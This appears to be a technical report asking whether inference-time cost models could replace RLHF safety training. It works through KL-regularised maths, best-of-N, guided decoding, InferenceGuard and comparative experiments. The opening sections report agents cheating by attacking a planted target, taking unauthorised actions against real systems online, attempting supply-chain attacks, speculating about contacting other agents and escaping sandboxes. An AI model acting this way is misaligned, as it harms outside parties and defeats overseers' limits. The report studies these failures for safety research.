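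This spread is plausible because training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Each update that rewards cheating makes that cheating more likely, and it can also strengthen a general tendency to ignore what people meant. Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI built a test from cyber problems so hard that a model would usually fail, and planted a second, unauthorised target from which it could steal the answer. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it hadn't built training tasks to target that test, though it had penalised cheating elsewhere. However, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible, so suspicion of a test may explain some of the result.

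Replacing RLHF with a cost model wouldn't remove this problem. Developers would want to keep the tasks that teach a model to cheat, because those tasks are mostly there to make it more capable. The model would then learn to cheat without the safety training that discourages it, and the cost model would have to catch the consequences one action at a time. LeCun's architecture might avoid the problem by learning from prediction, with little reinforcement learning, but no such system yet does the work of a coding agent.

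### The 2026 incidents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved the same kind of very difficult cyber problem that OpenAI later used for the planted-target test. OpenAI has since studied whether agents working on separate tasks try to contact one another. On problems very similar to those in the incident, Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents and possible contact with them in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI says that its coding agents in general misbehave because they are too eager to finish the task and interpret instructions too permissively.

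Other agents also acted outside their assigned tasks in a cyber challenge that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran 122 times with several models. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

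UK AISI then tested Astra in simulations where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Every tool response came from another AI model, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some were supply-chain attacks, in which it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in two of 500 runs.

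In its own account of these simulations, published on 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra had been much better than Sol at staying within its task, so improvement on a developer's tests of a behaviour may not carry over to tests run by others.

Astra's reasoning also suggests it understood the issue. In a selected set of runs where violations were more likely, it considered the limits of its task every time but often exceeded them. It often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It is unclear whether it would do the same outside a simulation, because it frequently considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes noticed real inaccuracies in it.

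UK AISI disabled Sol's classifiers in the live challenge, so the classifiers couldn't mask the model's trained behavior. The live challenge and the simulations show that current training doesn't reliably keep an agent within limits it must infer, but they don't show that RLHF in the strict sense failed. Much of these models' other training rewards them for persisting with difficult tasks, and that may have pushed them past the limits. Nobody ran the same challenges with a version of Astra without safety training, which might have attacked far more often.

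The incidents are also weak evidence for a cost model. The fall from 60 runs to two came from stating the limits more clearly, and a cost model would also need someone to state them, or would have to infer them from the same instructions. A judge with no task of its own to finish might be more likely to respect a limit it recognised. That is a reasonable argument for adding such a judge, but OpenAI doesn't think one could replace training. It regards monitoring as an extra layer and writes of the model's underlying alignment that "there is no substitute for this".

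Newer training has reduced the problem in at least one developer's tests. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Even if suspicion explains part of the fall, the kind of training that cost models would replace is still improving.

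### What a replacement would have to do

A learned cost model that took over the safety role of post-training would have to meet these requirements, starting from a language model that had received no safety training:

1. **Accuracy on requests.** It should prevent almost all clearly harmful answers while blocking very few harmless ones. Anthropic's figures from late 2025, 99.78% harmless responses and 0.23% unnecessary refusals, are a fair standard for plain requests.
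2. **Useful answers.** Blocking is not enough. The system still has to follow instructions, and it needs a good answer available when it rejects a bad one.
3. **Honesty about its work.** It should detect a false claim to have searched, tested or finished something, which requires access to what the system did.
4. **Authorisation.** It should recognise when an agent is exceeding its task, including when nobody has spelled out the limit.
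5. **Resistance to attack.** It should hold up against people who try repeatedly and adapt their wording, at least as well as a trained model does.
6. **A sound target.** It should measure harm and not how much people like an answer, and it should keep doing so when the system searches hard for low scores.
7. **Durability.** It should keep working after someone fine-tunes the language model, and it should be difficult to remove.

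Current post-training doesn't fully meet any of the last four, so a cost model could fall short on those and still be an improvement.

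## How does optimising at inference time differ from fine-tuning in theory?

In theory, fine-tuning a language model on a reward can produce exactly the same distribution of answers as using that reward to select outputs from the unchanged model. This equivalence holds only with perfect training and unlimited sampling, but it helps separate the problems both methods share from those caused by each method falling short of that ideal.

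### The distribution both methods aim at

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and q(y) the probability under some new distribution. The quantity to maximise is then

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

Without the penalty, the best q would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. With the penalty, the best distribution is

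q*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward scales each answer's reference probability up or down. If β is 1 and one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

To prove that q* is the best choice, rearrange its formula to get r(y) = β ln(q*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the quantity to maximise leaves

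β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at q = q*.

This argument does not depend on how the answers are produced. A developer could reach q* by changing the weights or by choosing among the reference model's outputs.

### Amortised inference

Nobody can calculate q* directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Both methods therefore approximate it.

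Korbak and colleagues describe RLHF as a search for the weights whose distribution is closest to q*. The same weights have to serve every prompt, which makes this a case of amortised inference, where a large one-off computation trains a network to produce approximate solutions directly instead of solving each new problem from scratch.

At inference time, a system can instead draw many answers from the reference model, weight each one by e^(r(y)/β), and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. The more answers it draws, the closer the distribution of its picks comes to q*.

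Amortisation also lets a model generalise. Training a model to refuse one request for a poison recipe usually makes it refuse similar requests too, whereas a sampler carries nothing over from one request to the next. But on a prompt unlike anything in training, the fine-tuned model's approximation may be poor, and a sampler could still do well if its cost model were accurate.

Real training doesn't reach the ideal either. Developers can also keep a model close to the reference by stopping training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result holds in that case. It treats such results as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

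Developers can train a model on its best sampled outputs, much as LeCun's agent distils its plans into a policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned it further on best-of-N outputs.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Using a reward model at inference time instead of during training can help only with the second problem, so it can't correct a reward model that favours flattery.

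### Putting a price on harm

Safe RLHF adds a limit to this problem. The average cost must be no higher than a budget, τ. Chittepu and colleagues show how to turn the limited problem back into an ordinary one with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that is zero or more. They add λ × (τ − average cost) to the quantity they want to maximise, which lowers it whenever the average cost exceeds the budget. For a fixed λ, the reward and cost then combine into one net score,

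r(y) − λ c(y)

and the solution has the same form as before, with the net score in place of the reward:

q_λ(y) = p(y) e^((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z_λ

λ is the price of harm. At a λ of 2, an answer with one extra unit of cost needs two extra points of reward to make up for it. The remaining problem is to find the right price, which means searching for one number instead of a whole distribution.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the best λ is easy to find. Let g(λ) be the highest value any distribution can achieve once the new term is included. The best λ minimises g. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under q_λ, so at the minimum the average cost equals the budget, unless the budget is already met at λ = 0. The curvature of g is the variance of the cost divided by β. Variance is never negative, so the average cost never rises as λ rises.

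Raising λ shrinks the weight of high-cost answers relative to low-cost ones, so probability shifts towards the low-cost answers. If all the answers to a prompt have the same cost, the variance in cost is zero and raising λ doesn't change their probabilities.

The developer can therefore find λ by binary search. They try a value, raise it if the average cost is over budget, lower it if not, and halve the remaining range each time.

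Suppose a model can give three answers to a dangerous question, and β is 1. The first three columns of numbers are invented, and the rest follow from the formula:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ ≈ 0.65 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed and harmful | 0.50 | 2 | +1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B: helpful and safe | 0.30 | 1 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| C: refusal | 0.20 | 0 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
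| Average cost | 0 | | | 0.57 | 0 | −0.34 |

When λ is 0, the weights are 3.69 for A (0.5 × e²), 0.82 for B and 0.20 for C, so A gets 3.69/4.71, or 78%, of the probability. When λ is 1, the net scores for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 1, and A's share falls to 33%.

With a budget of zero, a λ of 0.5 gives an average cost of 0.14, which is too high. A λ of 0.75 gives −0.10, which is lower than necessary, and 0.625 gives 0.02. The search settles at about 0.65. Economists would call this value of λ a shadow price, because it measures how much a slightly looser budget is worth. Loosening the budget from 0 to 0.1 raises the best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty by about 0.06, or roughly 0.1 times λ.

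### An average is not a limit on each answer

At a λ of 0.65, the system meets its budget exactly but still gives the harmful answer half the time, because the safe answers, with a cost of −1, offset the cost of the harmful ones.

The reference model also gave answer A half the time, with no reward or cost applied. Rewarding helpfulness raised that to 78%, and the safety constraint brought it back to 50%, so the constraint only undid the reward's effect.

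A stricter budget would help. To get A below 1%, λ has to rise to about 2.9, which corresponds to a budget of −0.98. No finite λ takes A to zero. The required λ can also rise very steeply as the budget nears the limit of what the reference model can do. For one small Llama model, Chittepu and colleagues needed a λ of 0.6 for a budget of −4 and 17.4 for −4.5, and no λ could meet a budget of −5.

Another option is to score every harmful answer 1 and every safe answer 0. The average cost is then the share of harmful answers, so a budget of 0.01 means that at most 1% of answers can be harmful. However, this treats a mild insult and instructions for a bomb as equally bad.

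The average is taken over prompts as well as answers. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated a single λ on 2,000 prompts, with 20 answers to each. If a chatbot later attracts many users who ask about cooking, its average cost falls and a recalibration would permit a lower λ, even though the dangerous questions are no less dangerous. If a larger share of the questions is dangerous, the old λ may no longer meet the budget. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values, but they have no proof that this is enough.

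A hard constraint instead multiplies an answer's probability by 1 if the answer is acceptable and by 0 if it isn't, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. In the three-answer example, forbidding A leaves B with 80% and C with 20%. The average reward drops from 1.40 under the zero budget to 0.80, so the hard constraint makes the system safer but less useful.

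Fine-tuning alone can't impose such a constraint exactly, because a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability. A system that rejects A and samples again can impose it exactly, but only on the cost model's score, which may be wrong. Suppose A stands for a whole family of harmful answers, and the cost model misclassifies one in ten of them as safe. If the system still favours high rewards among the answers that pass, 27% of its output will be harmful. This is well above one in ten because the harmful answers that pass have the highest reward.

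### How far best-of-N can go

Best-of-N is the simplest way to approximate q*, but it doesn't sample from q* exactly. It always picks the top-ranked answer, whether that answer scored slightly or much higher than the others.

Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.91 for 1,000. Many researchers had treated it as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs. Always picking the better one only doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however many samples the system draws. The formula is close to exact when repeats among the samples are very rare, as they usually are with long answers. Mroueh (2024) gave a more general proof of the same bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large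 Language Models*.

Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each additional unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Moving a model further by fine-tuning requires longer training, but each answer then takes the same compute to generate as before.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N approaches the best possible distribution as answers get longer, when N is e raised to the power of the allowed divergence. The result assumes that each token is independent of the others and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Real text doesn't meet these assumptions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

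The number of samples needed is still the difficulty, because the divergence these results allow grows with the length of the answer. At a divergence of 0.01 per token, an answer of 100 tokens needs about three samples and one of 1,000 tokens needs about 22,000. The gap that shrinks to zero is also measured per token, so the gap for a whole answer need not disappear. For single-token outputs, Balasundaram and Rameshwar found that the two distributions are identical only if the rewards follow one particular exponential curve.

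This affects the choice of λ, the weight given to harm. Chittepu and colleagues treat their λ as exact for methods that sample complete answers, including best-of-N, but it isn't exact in the three-answer example. At a λ of 0.65, B has a higher net score than A, so best-of-16 picks B whenever it appears among the samples, which is 99.7% of the time. If λ is slightly below 0.5, A ranks first and the system picks A almost every time. As λ rises between these values, the average cost jumps from nearly +1 to nearly −1, and it can be zero only if the system breaks ties at random. The jump would smooth out over thousands of varied prompts, but a developer should still measure the cost of the answers that best-of-N selects, as Chittepu and colleagues did.

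Guided decoding is further from the theory. To choose the next token correctly, a system would have to average over every possible completion of the answer. It can't do this, so Chittepu and colleagues call their λ a heuristic when they use it for guided decoding.

### Answers the model rarely gives

Selection can only choose among answers the reference model produces. If 5% of its answers to a prompt are acceptable, the probability that 32 samples contain none is 0.95³², or 19%. Getting that below 1% takes 90 samples, or about 4,600 if only one answer in a thousand is acceptable. The divergence formula also implies that 32 samples cannot guarantee an acceptable answer. Moving all the probability onto the acceptable 5% requires a KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.0, but best-of-32 can reach at most 2.5.

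Theorists call this problem coverage, and an average over prompts can hide it. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on another, which averages to just under 50%. With 32 samples, the system will almost always have an acceptable answer to the first prompt, but almost one time in five it will have none for the second, which is the kind of prompt an attacker will look for.

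A developer can guarantee one safe candidate by always adding a standard refusal to the list. This solves the safety problem if the judge correctly rates the other candidates as dangerous, but the user still gets no useful answer.

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning begins with the same limitation, because it can only reward answers that the model gives, but its progress accumulates. If early updates raise the share of acceptable answers from 5% to 10%, the next round has twice as many good examples to reinforce, whereas best-of-N starts from the original 5% every time. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach the model answers that it would almost never have found by itself.

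Drawing more samples also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed cases in which the loss from using an imperfect reward model grows at least as fast as the square root of N, the number of samples.

### How much data does the judge need?

Most theory on inference-time methods assumes that a reasonably good reward model already exists. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask how much data it takes to learn to select good answers from scratch. In their setup, every answer is either good or bad, and for almost every prompt the reference model gives a good answer with probability at least γ.

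There is a proof that a learner can succeed if and only if a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. The alignment dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of answer pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of winners. Knowing some of the winners in such a set reveals nothing about the others. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, no finite amount of data is enough in general.

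When d is finite, their method trains a model to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the candidates and returns the one with the most wins. To keep the error rate at or below ε, it is enough to draw

k ≥ (1/γ) ln(2/ε)

candidates. If γ is 5% and ε is 1%, that means 106 candidates. The number of training prompts that the proof requires grows roughly as d × k²/ε. With these figures, k²/ε is already more than a million, before multiplying by d and by a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. This is an amount that suffices, and a better method might need far less. But it shows why coverage matters for training as well as for sampling. Halving γ doubles the number of candidates and quadruples the bound on training data.

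Hanneke and colleagues also show that the most obvious approach, training a judge in advance to label single answers good or bad, can fail. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt run from very cautious to very detailed, and every answer up to some cutoff is good. The cutoff varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt, and the model's answers fall just on either side of it, so the judge can't be used to predict where the cutoff lies for a new prompt. But if at least one candidate is good, the most cautious one must be, so comparing the candidates and picking that one solves the problem without any training data.

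This result doesn't rule out a cost model like the one in Safe RLHF, which outputs a number and could therefore learn that more detail means more danger. But it suggests that choosing the safest of several answers can be much easier than deciding whether an answer is safe enough. A hard constraint requires the second judgement. The tournament always returns a winner, even when every candidate is dangerous, so it can't enforce one.

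The theory also assumes that future prompts resemble the training prompts and that one of the reward functions under consideration is exactly right. An attacker would try to break the first assumption, and a learned judge of harm probably doesn't satisfy the second.

### Who pays, and what can change

If both methods used the same judge and approximated q* perfectly, a user couldn't tell from the answers which method had produced them, but the developer would still notice several differences.

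Fine-tuning requires the developer to do most of the computation before release, while selection requires whoever runs the model to do extra computation on every request. Suppose, as an invented example, that fine-tuning takes as much computation as generating 100 million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request, so after about 6.7 million requests it has used more computation than fine-tuning, even without counting the judge. That is very few requests for a popular chatbot, but a specialised system may never get that many.

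Tightening the budget in the three-answer example from 0 to −0.5 raises λ from 0.65 to about 1.2. A developer who relies on selection can find the new λ from the old samples and their scores. A developer who has already fine-tuned the model can also avoid retraining by applying the difference in λ at inference time. If fine-tuning has reached the distribution for a λ of 0.65, reweighting the model's answers with an extra 0.35 gives exactly the distribution for a λ of 1.

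Combining the methods also reduces the compute needed to enforce a hard constraint. After fine-tuning with a λ of 2.9, a filter that forbids A discards about 1% of answers instead of half. If someone then removes the filter, A appears in about 1% of answers instead of half.

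## How well do cost models steer language models compared with fine-tuning?

In experiments on small language models, choosing the best of several complete answers came close to fine-tuning for safety. Steering the model token by token did worse, mostly because it made the answers less helpful. Chittepu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They compared several inference-time methods with Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' constrained fine-tuning method, and found that Safe RLHF still gave the best combination of helpfulness and safety.

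### Choosing among complete answers

The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest net score r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ is the weight on cost. Chittepu and colleagues used 20 samples and raised the sampling temperature to 1.2, which makes the candidates more varied.

The right λ depends on N, the number of candidate answers per prompt. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ with 20 candidates and warn that the same value would be too aggressive with fewer, because the system couldn't move as far from the reference model as it could during calibration.

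Rejection sampling is a closely related method. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes it as an attempt to approximate RLHF's ideal distribution, using a preset reward threshold to define an acceptable answer. The threshold was 12 for one reward model. Since reward scales have no natural zero, a developer who switches reward models has to find a new threshold.

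### Guiding each token

Guided decoding intervenes while the model is still writing. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced a well-known version, Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, in *ARGS* (2024). It gives each candidate for the next token a score:

score = ln p(token) + w × r(text so far + token)

Here p is the reference model's probability and w is a weight the developer chooses. In the greedy version, the system takes the k most likely tokens, scores them, adds the highest-scoring one to the text and repeats. To include safety, the developer replaces r with r − λc.

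Suppose someone asks whether two painkillers are safe together. For the first word of its answer, the language model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, while the reward model scores "Yes" 0 and "No" 1. Each word's total score is its log probability plus w times its reward. When w is 1, "Yes" scores higher (−0.51 against −0.61), but when w is 2, "No" does (0.39 against −0.51). The choice of w can therefore change the answer, and there is no standard value. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used 0.5 on four benchmarks and 1 on a fifth, and Chittepu and colleagues used 2.

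The example also takes for granted that a reward model can sensibly score an answer that is one word long.

### Why half-finished text is hard to score

Take an answer that begins "The quickest way into a locked car is to". It might go on to recommend a locksmith or to explain how to break in. The fragment itself is neither safe nor harmful, so the useful quantity is the average cost of the complete answers that begin this way. This average is called the value of the fragment. If 70% of continuations recommend a locksmith, at a cost of −1, and 30% explain how to break in, at a cost of 2, the value is

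0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1

Training a cost model only on complete answers doesn't teach it to output −0.1 for the fragment. It might score the fragment badly for being unfinished, or give it a low cost until the instructions have already appeared. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the poor results of ARGS in their tests to this mismatch. They also tried PARGS, which trains the reward model on partial answers but gives every fragment the preference label of the whole answer. If an answer lost a comparison because of its last paragraph, its harmless first sentence is also labeled as worse.

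Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a network to predict the value directly. One way, based on an earlier method, FUDGE, is to generate complete answers with the frozen model, score them, and train the network to predict each final score from every partial answer leading to it. The same partial answer can lead to different final scores, so the best prediction is their average.

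Their own method, CD-Q, trains each prediction to agree with the predictions one token later. For unfinished text, the target is

Σ p(token) V(text + token)

where V is the network's current estimate. For a finished answer, the target is the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from answers that the frozen model didn't write, although training still needs the frozen model's probabilities for the next token.

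Even a perfect value function would leave an error. It predicts what happens if the frozen model finishes the answer alone, whereas the system will go on steering. Suppose every continuation of one opening has a reward of 1, while another opening leads to 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Both have a value of 1, so token-by-token guidance treats them as equally good. But a system that can steer towards the 2s should prefer the second opening. RLHF's ideal distribution does, multiplying its probability by 4.2 when β is 1, compared with 2.7 for the safe bet. (The averages of e^r for the two openings are 4.2 and 2.7, before rescaling.)

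Mudgal and colleagues also combined guided decoding with best-of-N by sampling several blocks of text, keeping the block with the highest value and continuing from there. They report that this reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. Repeated selection is efficient because its effects add up. Choosing among four candidates gives a KL divergence of at most 0.64 per block, so ten blocks allow up to 6.4. Best-of-N would need about 1,570 complete answers for the same bound.

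These experiments used a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, and a single reward that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about separate cost models. However, a value function trained for one language model also worked on another without further training, so a developer using one for safety might not have to retrain it for every new release.

### Spending a safety budget

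InferenceGuard is more ambitious, because it tries to limit the cost of every response instead of the average. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each response a budget and update it as the text grows:

remaining budget = (previous budget − cost of the new text) / γ

The discount factor γ, 0.999 in their experiments, makes later costs count slightly less. A response that uses up its budget fails. The search works as follows:

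1. **Sample.** The frozen model writes many possible continuations, 128 blocks of 32 tokens in the main tests.
2. **Check the budget.** A continuation gets a very large penalty if it has used up the budget. A separate network, the critic, can also predict that it will do so later, which brings the same penalty.
3. **Rank.** The system orders the rest by expected reward and keeps the best quarter.
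4. **Try again if necessary.** If every continuation fails, the model samples new ones, with a lower probability for any token that appeared at the same position in a failed attempt.
5. **Continue.** The system extends the survivors in the same way until it has complete answers, then returns the best.

The critic is a value function with two outputs, one predicting whether the response will finish within its budget and the other predicting its reward. It reads the language model's internal activations instead of the text, so it can be fairly small, with about 0.7 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses from the frozen model to each training prompt.

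The penalty for running out of budget is so large that extra reward can't offset it, as it could if harm carried a fixed penalty.

### What "almost surely safe" means

Ji and colleagues prove that an exact solution to the budgeted problem, with an unlimited penalty for running out, stays within budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. The proof assumes that staying within budget is possible.

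"Safe" in this theorem means safe according to the cost model. If the cost model gives a recipe for poison a cost of 1, the recipe counts as safe under the theorem. Ji and colleagues list the quality of the cost model as a limitation. The proof can't make the cost model more accurate, but it is still useful because it removes a problem with expected-cost constraints, which allow harmless answers to offset harmful ones.

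The implemented system also doesn't achieve what the theorem guarantees. It searches a limited number of continuations, and on one model without safety training, 5.5% of its responses exceeded the budget as measured by its own cost model. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, since otherwise a few harmless sentences could offset the cost of a harmful one. But the average costs in one of the paper's tables are all negative, between −0.5 and −1.05, so it is unclear whether the implementation meets this condition.

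### What InferenceGuard achieved

The main tests used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-critical instructions, and two models with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 had been trained with Safe RLHF. A response counted as safe if its total cost stayed within a budget of 10. One baseline was beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers and extends them all.

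| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 6.15 | 0.7 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 0.8 |
| ARGS, fixed price | 75.8% | 3.21 | 63.4 | 81.0% | 2.26 | 72.6 |
| Best-of-128, fixed price | 49.4% | 5.31 | 8.0 | 85.7% | 6.58 | 14.5 |
| Best-of-128, budget | 58.6% | 7.22 | 9.8 | 97.2% | 9.05 | 9.6 |
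| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 14.6 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 9.8 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 94.5% | 6.50 | 15.1 | 100% | 10.27 | 9.8 |

The comparison that matters most for replacing RLHF is between Alpaca with InferenceGuard and Beaver without steering. The steered Alpaca gave safe responses 94.5% of the time, against 75.9% for Beaver, and had a slightly higher reward, but it took nearly 20 times as long per response. This is the best result for an inference-time method in either set of experiments, and best-of-128 did far worse.

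More samples would not have made best-of-N much safer. With the penalty weight fixed at 10, going from 128 to 256 samples raised the share of safe Alpaca responses only from 52.7% to 55.2%, as one would expect if Alpaca hardly ever gives a low-cost answer to some of the prompts. InferenceGuard probably did so much better because it pushes the model away from continuations that have already failed. It reached 88.1% even without the critic.

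However, Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide InferenceGuard's search and to determine whether its answers were safe. They therefore had a separate language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, compare each method's answers with Alpaca's own. InferenceGuard won 76.8% of the comparisons on harmlessness, and beam search with a budget and 256 samples won 75%. In the main results, which gave both methods 128 samples, InferenceGuard had led by more than 35 percentage points. Much of that lead may therefore be specific to the cost model.

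The separate judge didn't compare the steered Alpaca with Beaver, so the claim that InferenceGuard can beat Safe RLHF rests only on the cost model that InferenceGuard was optimising.

The safety rates also vary with the choice of cost model. On prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, 95% of responses from Vicuna-7B were safe without steering, compared with 23.5% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model is newer and had safety training, so it seems unlikely to be that much less safe. Ji and colleagues used different cost models for the two, which probably explains much of the difference.

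### A direct comparison with fine-tuning

Chittepu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on Alpaca's examples of instructions and responses, and used the resulting models as the reference models for every method. They trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, then either fine-tuned each reference model further or left it frozen and steered it.

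The two fine-tuning methods were Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. SafeDPO adapts the preference data to account for safety and then applies direct preference optimisation, without reinforcement learning.

The frozen models had therefore learned to follow instructions but had no RLHF. They may also have picked up some refusals from the Alpaca responses, which an OpenAI model wrote. The experiment tests whether steering can replace the preference stage of training, not all safety-related fine-tuning.

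At the calibrated λ of 0.6, best-of-20 met Llama's budget of −4 with an average cost of −4.13. But it averaged −3.50 with no weight on cost, and even the very high λ needed for a budget of −4.5 lowered the average only to −4.52. The cost model could therefore change the average by only about one unit, however high the developer set λ. It is also hard to say how much harm one unit represents, because Chittepu and colleagues describe training the cost model only on pairwise comparisons, without the term that Safe RLHF uses to place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe.

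They tested the Llama versions on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts (and the Qwen versions on 256). One pair of judges consisted of a dedicated reward model and a dedicated cost model from the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF. According to these judges:

- **Safe RLHF** had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.
- **Best-of-20 with the calibrated cost** was the best inference-time method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and remained competitive on harmlessness.
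- **Best-of-20 without a cost** gave highly harmful answers, while raising λ to 2 made the answers less helpful for little gain in safety.
- **ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q** were more harmless than the reference model but less helpful. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three.

Safety scores alone can overstate how well guided decoding works, because a system can become harmless by writing answers too short or too poor to be useful. When Ji and colleagues steered Alpaca with ARGS using only a cost model, the share of safe responses rose to 81.6%, but the average reward fell from 6.15 to 0.19, and most of the answers were very short.

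Chittepu and colleagues plotted the scores instead of tabulating them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. They also wrote their own versions of SafeDPO and CD-Q because neither had public code, and they used language models to help implement baselines such as CD-Q. The original developers' versions might have performed better.

### When the judges disagree

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the same answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF again came first, and best-of-20 scored about the same as SafeDPO. CD-Q scored much better than it had with the dedicated judges, while ARGS and PARGS were still rated unhelpful.

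Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-20 responses nearly the same whether λ was zero, calibrated or too high. If those ratings were accurate, adding the cost model to best-of-N had almost no benefit.

Chittepu and colleagues explain this by the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all the methods and values of λ. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the dedicated judges, where 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise and fall together and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. They conclude that both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings mostly reflect general quality. A method that trades some helpfulness for safety would then hardly change its ratings, so they recommend relying on the dedicated judges.

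This is plausible, but a low correlation shows only that the two scores measure different things, and the cost score may still not measure harm. The dedicated judges also have a lot in common with the steering models, because the same research group produced the judges and BeaverTails. If best-of-N selects a harmful answer because the steering cost model scored it as safe, a judge with similar training may well score it as safe too. GPT-4o-mini is more independent but perhaps worse at detecting harm. Neither Chittepu and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues report asking people to rate the answers, which would have been the obvious way to settle the question.

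Safe RLHF came first under both kinds of judge, best-of-N was close to SafeDPO, and ARGS did badly. The two kinds of judge gave different results on whether the calibrated cost made best-of-N any safer.

### Larger models and longer conversations

The largest model in either set of experiments had 8 billion parameters. Chittepu and colleagues repeated their calibration on Llama-3.1-8B and found that λ again kept the average cost within budget, but they report no comparison with fine-tuning at that size.

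A larger language model could favour either cost models or fine-tuning. It should produce good answers more often, which gives best-of-N more to choose from, but it may also write harmful answers that a small cost model doesn't recognise. Both effects seem likely, and these experiments can't show which would be bigger.

The tests also used single prompts and scored each response on its own. In a longer conversation, several answers might each be acceptable but add up to something dangerous. InferenceGuard's budget resets with each response, so it wouldn't cover the total unless the developer carried the budget over. Ji and colleagues say they have yet to analyse whether their guarantee would still hold under jailbreaks, which they leave to future work.

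### What the search costs

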